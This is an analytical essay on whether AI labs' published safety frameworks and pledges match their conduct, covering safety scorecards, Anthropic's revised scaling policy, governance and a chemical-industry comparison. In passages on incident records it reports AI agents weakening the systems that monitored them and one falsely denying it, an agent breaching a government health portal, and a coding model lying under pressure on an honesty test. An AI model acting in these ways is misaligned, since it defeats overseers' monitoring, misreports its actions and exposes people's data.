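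The reviewers' findings on whistleblowing come closer to testing whether companies do what they say, because the index grades the written policy and the company's record separately. The reviewers judged the record inconsistent with the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Meta, for example, had a reasonable written policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Four out of nine companies is a large share, particularly as several of the others had no policy to compare with their record.

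### Promises that loosen

A published promise can't predict much about what a lab will do if the lab rewrites it first. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the limits for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI had also promised to let outsiders attack its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them access to unredacted documents. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and named the three councils that would oversee its decisions. The third version omits both the figure and the councils.

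Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for these changes. The companies may have had good reasons. A company can improve its testing while simplifying its paperwork, and the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's newer version with covering more kinds of risk. Anthropic did explain at length why version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so outsiders could judge its reasons even though they could no longer count on the pause. By mid-2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

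A looser promise can sometimes lead to more honest testing. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if a test result would automatically stop a very profitable launch, everyone involved has a reason to hope the test finds no dangerous capabilities.

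Other promises depend on what rivals do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's third framework allows a similar comparison with competitors, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

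This reasoning is sound for a single lab. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, refusing to give it protects nobody and may lose the lab customers. But the reasoning fails when every lab follows it. Suppose three labs each let through 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and each promises to let through at most 2 percentage points more than its worst rival. The first lab's next model lets through 7 per cent, the second lab's 9 and the third's 11. All three labs have kept their promises, yet the highest failure rate has more than doubled in three releases.

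Clauses like these make it harder to predict a lab's conduct from its framework, because a reader also has to know how good the worst rival's safeguards are and what the lab thinks of them. Still, a lab that says in advance when it will relax its safeguards tells outsiders more than one that promises never to relax them and later drops the promise.

### The 20 per cent pledge

A few promises are specific enough to check against what labs later did. The best known is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

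Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They were anonymous and may have had grievances, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources agreed on the shortfall, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

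It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the total in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise before 2027. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected other teams to contribute, so it could argue that their work counts.

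The words "secured to date" also matter. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and it gave the team 5 units a year for four years. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent in the first year to less than 0.2 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI would have fully kept its promise under one reading, but most people who remembered "20 per cent" would have imagined a much larger share.

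Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research, although Kahn's article had appeared seven months before their cut-off date. Their rules excluded press reports so that every company would be judged on evidence it controlled. They did withhold the point for empowering trust and safety teams. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted "safe" and related words in OpenAI's web articles and found 64 uses in 2022, 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, the year the team closed. They did not adjust for how much OpenAI published, so part of the growth comes from a larger volume of text. Still, a reader who judged OpenAI by its vocabulary would have thought that safety was becoming more important there.

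The same percentage came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI, which had paused some frontier training, estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take a sixth of its total computing power. This is OpenAI's own figure, but it describes ongoing use, which is much better evidence of practice than a plan for the next four years. Anthropic saw no need to pause. Its models may have given it less reason to, or it may have been less cautious, and we can't tell which from the scorecards.

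### Disputed breaches

Gallagher draws on a tracker kept by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares labs' promises with their releases. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for hacking ability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against pursuing their own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear.

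In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report, which suggests that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

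In both cases the company had some grounds to dispute that it had broken its promise, and no outside body could settle the dispute before the release. The cases show that a framework can fail to constrain a launch, but not how often this happens, because a watchdog looks for broken promises and has little reason to count those that labs keep.

### More faults, or a better search?

Incident records can mislead, as paperwork can, even though no company wants to invent a scandal. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A lab that had published none would look safer, but it might only have looked less hard for misbehavior.

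Suppose a careful lab has 20 incidents in a year and detects 80 per cent of them, while a careless lab has 50 and detects 10 per cent. If both publish everything they find, the careful lab reports 16 incidents and the careless one reports 5. Customers who judge safety by the number of reported incidents will choose the careless lab, which gives both labs a commercial reason to monitor less.

The cluster in May and June could mean that OpenAI's agents behaved worse in those months, or that the company searched those months more thoroughly. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied it. If OpenAI had missed this, its monitors would have recorded fewer incidents from then on, and a simple count would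 have made its record look better.

Delay in disclosure is easier to interpret than the number of cases. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That three-month delay counts against OpenAI whether its total number of cases is high or low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, now has a section on incident response and disclosure, so outsiders can compare future delays with a stated procedure.

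Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. The number of incidents at a lab could be estimated similarly by having two teams search the same logs independently. If the lab's team finds 20 incidents, an outside team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the lab's team found two thirds of the outside team's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 30. The total may be higher, because both teams could miss the same well-hidden incidents. Even so, the lab's detection rate would be far more useful to investors than its raw count.

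### Safety scores that follow capability

Test scores have a different flaw. Ren, Basart and colleagues found in 2024 that many of them mostly track a model's general capability. Scores on tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics correlated closely with capability, while scores on some tests of bias and harmful tendencies did not.

Adjusting safety scores for capability can reverse a ranking of labs. In an invented example, one lab's model scores 90 for capability and 85 for safety, while another's scores 60 and 70, so the first looks safer. But if models with a capability of 90 typically score 88 for safety, and models with a capability of 60 typically score 62, the first lab is 3 points below what is expected and the second is 8 points above. The first model may still be the safer one to use, but the adjustment matters when someone wants to reward a lab's effort.

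Some of the same researchers then helped to build MASK, a test published in 2025 that separates honesty from knowledge by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. More capable models knew more but were not reliably more honest, so a lab couldn't expect to pass just by training a bigger model. xAI adopted the test in its August 2025 framework and promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The better test made the breach easy to see but didn't prevent the release. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just within the limit.

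Capability may well influence the wider scorecards too. The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of safety benchmarks, and its reviewers warned that strong scores on them can coexist with serious harm. The three companies it ranks highest also develop some of the most capable models. They have the money for large safety teams and long reports, and get more attention from journalists.

### What the scores say about the covariance

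Rewarding display can make the industry safer only if display and practice are closely linked. The scorecards for the White House pledges and for company frameworks are weak evidence of that link, because both score published documents. A company with a large policy department would do well on both whether or not its engineers followed the policies. Eight companies in the table have both scores, and the correlation between them is about 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, which mainly shows that two measures of display agree.

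The index allows a slightly better comparison because it grades frameworks separately from other things. Converting its letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.95 across the nine companies between grades for frameworks and for risk assessment, meaning the tests companies have run. Much of the evidence about those tests comes from the companies' own reports. The correlation is about 0.70 between frameworks and "current harms", which covers benchmark results, incidents and military use. The link is weaker where companies have less control over the evidence, as one would expect if good reporting explains part of the link.

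Even 0.70 would be well above the break-even value of one third in the invented industry used earlier. It is the best support in these data for the view that labs which promise more also behave better, and it counts against critics who think frameworks are only for show. It may still be too high, because reviewers who admired a company's framework could have been more lenient about its harms, and because capability raises both grades. Current harms are also weak evidence about precautions against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

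With nine companies, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.70 runs from 0.06 to 0.93. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the estimate to 0.56 and extends the interval below zero. The nine companies make up much of the industry, so they can fairly be treated as the whole population rather than a sample. The estimate would still be uncertain, because the grades contain errors and a change at Anthropic alone could shift it.

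Even if someone could measure practice perfectly and found a correlation of 0.5 between published promises and practice, they would need about 97 labs to be confident at the usual level that the true value was above one third. Adding indicators can make each company's score more accurate, but scoring nine companies on 37 indicators still gives a sample of only nine.

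## Has Anthropic's rise spread safer practice or only safety claims?

A correlation across nine companies can't show whether one of them changed the others. It helps to trace a single practice from the lab that started it to the labs that copied it. Anthropic is the obvious first case because it is the largest lab founded over safety concerns, and its founders expected their success to make rivals more careful.

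### The race to the top

Dario Amodei calls this theory the "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes as making safety something that AI companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this could work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic's risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Many people also join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

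Competition for recruits could spread safety practices even if nobody at a rival lab cares about safety. Suppose a rival loses ten recruits a year because Anthropic has published a safety framework and it hasn't, and it values each recruit at $5 million. Spending $1 million on a framework to avoid losing $50 million worth of recruits would be worthwhile. But if the ten chose Anthropic because it holds models back for extra testing, and doing the same would cost the rival $500 million a year, the rival would accept the loss. Recruits have also never worked at the company they turned down, so they mostly compare what each lab shows to applicants. Recruitment should therefore spread cheap, visible practices faster than expensive or hidden ones.

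Candidates may also exaggerate how much they value a practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever Anthropic is known for. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That might do some good for a while, but a rival that adopted the practice and saw no improvement in hiring could quietly drop it.

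Speed is a bigger problem. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that this company also accelerates the field. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent.

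Competition could easily erase that gain of 7 points. If Anthropic's presence makes every lab hurry, and this lowers both figures by 7 points, the overall chance falls back to just under 60 per cent. If Anthropic's example also makes rivals careful enough to add 5 points to their figure, the overall chance rises to 63 per cent and staying is worthwhile again. The case for Anthropic therefore depends on how much it speeds up its rivals and how much more careful it makes them, and nobody has measured either.

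People who know Anthropic well disagree about the balance. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team there and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with important precedents on safety and transparency, but believes it significantly accelerated the race and pressured OpenAI and Google to do the same. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed, but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

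### How the Responsible Scaling Policy spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model became able to do certain dangerous things, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready or pause development and deployment. No company had published a framework like it before, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

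| Company | First framework | What its text shared with the RSP | Conduct since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Graded levels of danger, with limits on releasing and developing models above them | Added biological safeguards in 2025; disputed what its own rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical capability levels, each linked to safeguards | Cited an older model's tests for the updated Deep Think, then said it had run more |
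| Meta | February 2025 | Thresholds that would stop a release or, at the highest level, development | Had weakened or abandoned its pause pledge by mid-2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Numerical limits on dangerous abilities | Released Grok 4 without the usual report; released a coding model over its honesty limit |

Written safety frameworks clearly spread, but Anthropic was not the only cause. METR, the evaluation organisation, was promoting the same idea in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments got companies to promise to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, more than a year after Anthropic's. This looks more like a response to governments than to lost recruits. Anthropic still mattered, because governments can more easily ask for a framework when one company has already shown that it can write one and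 operate under it.

Biological safeguards are the best evidence that some safer practices spread, as well as safety claims. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In July OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent the safeguards that its own framework required for a "high" biological risk, also as a precaution. Such filters turn away some legitimate biologists, so both companies accepted a drawback to keep their promises. OpenAI might have installed filters anyway, since the leading models were reaching this capability level at about the same time. But a written threshold gave its safety staff a commitment they could cite.

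Exceptions to safety commitments have spread as well. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind and Meta have their own.

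### What has safety cost Anthropic?

Other labs' copying of Anthropic would matter less if Anthropic's own safety work consisted mostly of written statements. Amodei's best evidence that it goes further is a list of decisions that cost the company money, which he posted in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos, support for California's AI safety law SB 53, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon.

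The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case, because Anthropic knew it could be punished for refusing. It kept its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even after the Department of War threatened it. Its contract, announced in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is little more than one day's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, although the company was much smaller in February. The supply-chain label that followed was potentially far more expensive, because it also gave military contractors a reason to avoid Claude.

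The refusal did not start a race to the top among military suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night, and Sam Altman said it included limits on the same two uses. Anthropic's position spread to a rival within hours if those limits bind the department, but if they mostly restate existing law, OpenAI copied only the wording and took Anthropic's customer. To know which happened, outsiders would need the full contract and some record of how the department uses the models. The episode also concerns what customers do with a model, so it is little evidence of how well Anthropic tests for weapons risks or loss of control.

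Anthropic's reports on its own models take less effort to produce, but outsiders can check parts of them. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. A lab that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to publish enough detail for METR to find fault.

In the newest case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so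 six weeks could be a large part of any lead.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be safetywashing, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is plausible because more than 100 transferred staff would know whether their new jobs were real, but it is less certain that they would know how the company used its chips.

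Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay, or about $100 billion at the offering's valuation. This casts some doubt on the earlier impression that investors dislike labs acting on their warnings. However, rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend, and may have affected the price. If short delays raise a lab's value, careless labs will start announcing them too, and the announcements will become weaker evidence that a lab is careful.

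### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months before this delay. The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the table compares its terms with those it replaced.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Less careful rivals | Start from strict safeguards and perhaps lower them | Start from weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or with a clear lead |
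| Security against theft by hostile states | A company commitment for a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing protections against help with biological and chemical weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
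| Future goals | Broad standards for later safety levels | A public Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its reasoning on a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

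The second reason is that the old rules pressured the company to find that its models were not dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy did some things really well, but its perverse effects were likely to grow as models became more capable. He does not think either version could keep risks low as a voluntary policy.

Critics care about both the pause and the people who believed in it. The exception for less careful rivals had been in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never presented the promise as conditional on competitors. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had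 relied on for important decisions. Someone who turned down another lab's offer because of the pause can't easily reverse that choice.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms, and that it is now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, Anthropic could have complied perfectly with its old policy and still failed to address much of what the public means by safety.

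Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception while arguing that its models added little risk, or drop it openly and add new kinds of reporting. They came to prefer the last option, but still worry that rivals who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

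That argument is convincing if the promise was never going to hold. But even a promise people doubt can help, because breaking it attracts attention from regulators and the press. Under version 3, Anthropic could publicly report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still release the model without breaking any rule. The new policy also relies heavily on Anthropic to evaluate its own work. It requires outside review of a report only for extremely capable models, and then only if the company has removed a significant amount from the published text.

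Anthropic seems to have kept getting credit for a promise after withdrawing it. In September, City AM still described the RSP as setting out when Anthropic would slow development. An investor who read only that would have credited the company with a commitment it had withdrawn seven months earlier. On the other hand, no rule required the delay in November. But the delay was short and Anthropic chose the timing, which is quite different from stopping because a test has gone badly just before a profitable launch.

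A less noticed clause in Anthropic's current safety policy could help the race to the top. Anthropic promises a serious effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost. Earlier versions mostly let Anthropic use comparisons with rivals to lower its standards, not raise them. If every lab made and kept the same promise, one lab's improvement would spread to all of them.

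### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

If the policy no longer forces a pause, someone with authority has to decide to pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is the company's main attempt to give that authority to people who don't profit from a launch. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it said the trustees would gain, in stages, the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order a delay themselves, so they need directors who will vote for one or replace a chief executive who refuses.

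The 2024 RSP required the board to approve policy changes "in consultation with" the Trust, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Under that rule, the board could have dropped the promise to pause even if every trustee had objected. Version 3 gives the Trust a veto in one situation. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are already about as dangerous, both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report. A lab in a race would probably use that excuse most often, so it makes sense to require the Trust's approval there, although Anthropic wrote the rule and could rewrite it.

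Shareholders can also overrule the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Suppose, hypothetically, that a change needs 75 per cent of votes and that founders and employees hold 30 per cent. Outside investors couldn't weaken the Trust without some founder or employee votes, which would protect the trustees from impatient shareholders. But if founders and employees wanted the change themselves, they would need only 45 of the other 70 percentage points. In this example, the Trust is least protected when it disagrees with management, which is when it would be most useful to the public.

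Employees also have influence beyond their shares. OpenAI's board had to take Altman back in 2023 after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same response if they blocked a launch that would make thousands of employees richer. But the trustees might find more support than OpenAI's board did, because Anthropic has hired many people who say they joined for its caution. Nobody can know how employees would respond until the trustees and the founders seriously disagree in public.

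### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by people who disagree on most other issues. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI) while racing to achieve it first. It also says that the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" but has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

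The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that AI ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories are so varied that the complaint is unlikely to come from one faction's dislike of Anthropic, but they probably have different reasons for signing. An advocate of faster AI may resent Anthropic's support for regulation, while a safety researcher may think Anthropic has supported too little regulation.

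Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed, yet their institute's index ranks Anthropic first. These judgements are compatible, because a C+ can be the highest grade in the index and still be far too low for a company that could cause a catastrophe. A lab can also lead on safety practice and overstate it the most. Suppose one lab practises 5 units of safety and displays 9, while another practises 3 and displays 4. An investor who trusts these displays and backs the first lab has chosen the more careful one, but overestimates its safety by 4 units.

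The statement's claim about lobbying refers partly to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had been promoting publicly for months and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

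Anthropic's record in California is also mixed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53 a year later. But after SB 1047 was amended, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and he says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

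In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses Anthropic of not acting on its own beliefs. He starts from its leaders' view that superintelligence could well destroy humanity and that nobody can stop its development, so they should build it more safely than others would. Soares does not claim to know whether that is moral, but he argues that anyone who takes on such a responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. In September a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account Amodei changed the subject to a former employee's complaints. A leader trying to change the circumstances would presumably have said yes and explained what governments should do.

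Amodei has since proposed legislation that would limit recursive self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next one. That partly answers Soares. Anthropic's own trial of the idea will last 14 days, a real but small restriction.

Calvin gave Amodei a list of nine actions that seemed hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public image. They included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automating AI research, the new RSP and a letter to Congress that gave a misconfiguration as the best explanation for incidents in which Claude hacked people. Amodei called the chips and computing deals ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He also wrote that something would be wrong if people didn't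 criticise a company of Anthropic's size harshly almost every day.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as frustrating. It has made expensive choices for safety and built a relatively strong but inadequate safety culture, but it has also done deeply disappointing things. He concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Whether that is good enough depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. If careful engineering can do it, Anthropic's faults are mostly fixable, but if the problem is much harder, being the most careful lab may not help much.

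Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good evidence against some cynics' view that warnings about AI are a sales trick. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent. Amodei discussed the danger in a recorded debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. Several researchers have also given up large sums to leave AI companies and warn about them.

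This shows that the fear is old and widely shared, but not that Anthropic acts on it, and the statement's signatories could accept nearly everything Alexander says. Zarkesh calls the founders sincere but explains how sincere people can go wrong. If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can look altruistic. They also have a reason to think badly of rivals, because the case for racing weakens if OpenAI turns out to be reasonably careful. By Zarkesh's account, the result over several years was that the company went from doubting that it should work on more capable models at all, to aiming to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

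### Telling pressure from pretence

A sincere lab in a race and a lab that mainly sells an image would make some decisions differently, and those decisions would be more useful evidence than safety frameworks or the founders' old emails. Both kinds of lab will publish frameworks and sometimes weaken them, and founders who were sincere in 2013 may run a very different company now.

January's restart of training is one such decision. Amodei has said that the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic wrote down in advance what "satisfied" meant, someone with access to those targets could check whether it met them, lowered them or resumed training without meeting them. The outside evaluators it has agreed to admit would be well placed to do this, and could also see whether Anthropic used the chips reserved for pretraining for anything else in December.

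Outsiders can use the Roadmap for a similar check. Anthropic has promised to keep old versions online, where anyone can compare them, and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. A lab under pressure will miss some goals and say so, while one concerned with its image will be more inclined to replace a difficult goal with an easier one before the deadline.

A harder test is whether Anthropic will follow a rival's lead when doing so brings it no credit. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, to help labs agree on a common pace. Zarkesh calls this some of the most closely guarded information in the industry and considers its release a real act of good faith, though he also suspects that a limit based on it would suit OpenAI. If the race to the top is about safety rather than being known as the safest lab, Anthropic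 should be glad to publish the same figures or propose a better measure that doesn't favour itself, even though copying OpenAI would do little for its reputation.

The most informative decisions are those that Anthropic did not expect outsiders to see. A list of launches that its testers delayed without any announcement would be strong evidence of sincerity, especially if it included the revenue lost to each delay. A list of objections that managers overruled would be equally useful as evidence against it. Private lobbying is also informative, because comparing a company's draft bills for legislators with its public essays shows how far its private requests match its public principles. In October, that comparison was possible only because of a leak.

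## What happened in other industries that rewarded visible good conduct?

Nobody has good data on what AI labs do out of public view, so nobody can show whether rewarding visible safety practices has improved that conduct. Better data exist for chemical plants, investment funds and cars, where companies had something to gain by looking responsible and researchers later measured what they had done.

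### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years the American public lost confidence in the whole chemical industry, and people who lived far from any plant made little distinction between companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe its six codes, which list more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

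US law separately required factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry. Polluting companies with well-known names had the most to gain from joining the programme, and the firms in it in 1990 were, other things equal, larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. They polluted more than expected for their branch of the industry, and they also worked in dirtier branches.

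In King and Lenox's simpler analysis, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not helped, but much less sure that it had done harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more fully.

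The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at the total could have concluded that Responsible Care was a success. But progress sped up after 1990 because of non-members, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest one possible reason is that critics turned their attention to non-members.

Firms chose whether to join, and those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined for help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking at each firm's other plants. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might persuade a company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. If similar Louisiana plants pollute more when their owners have joined for such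 reasons, membership is probably responsible. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimate that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this equalled losing between three and four years of progress.

If the company responded to the pressure by moving its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that move to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their assumptions were consistent with one another, but such tests can't entirely rule out this error.

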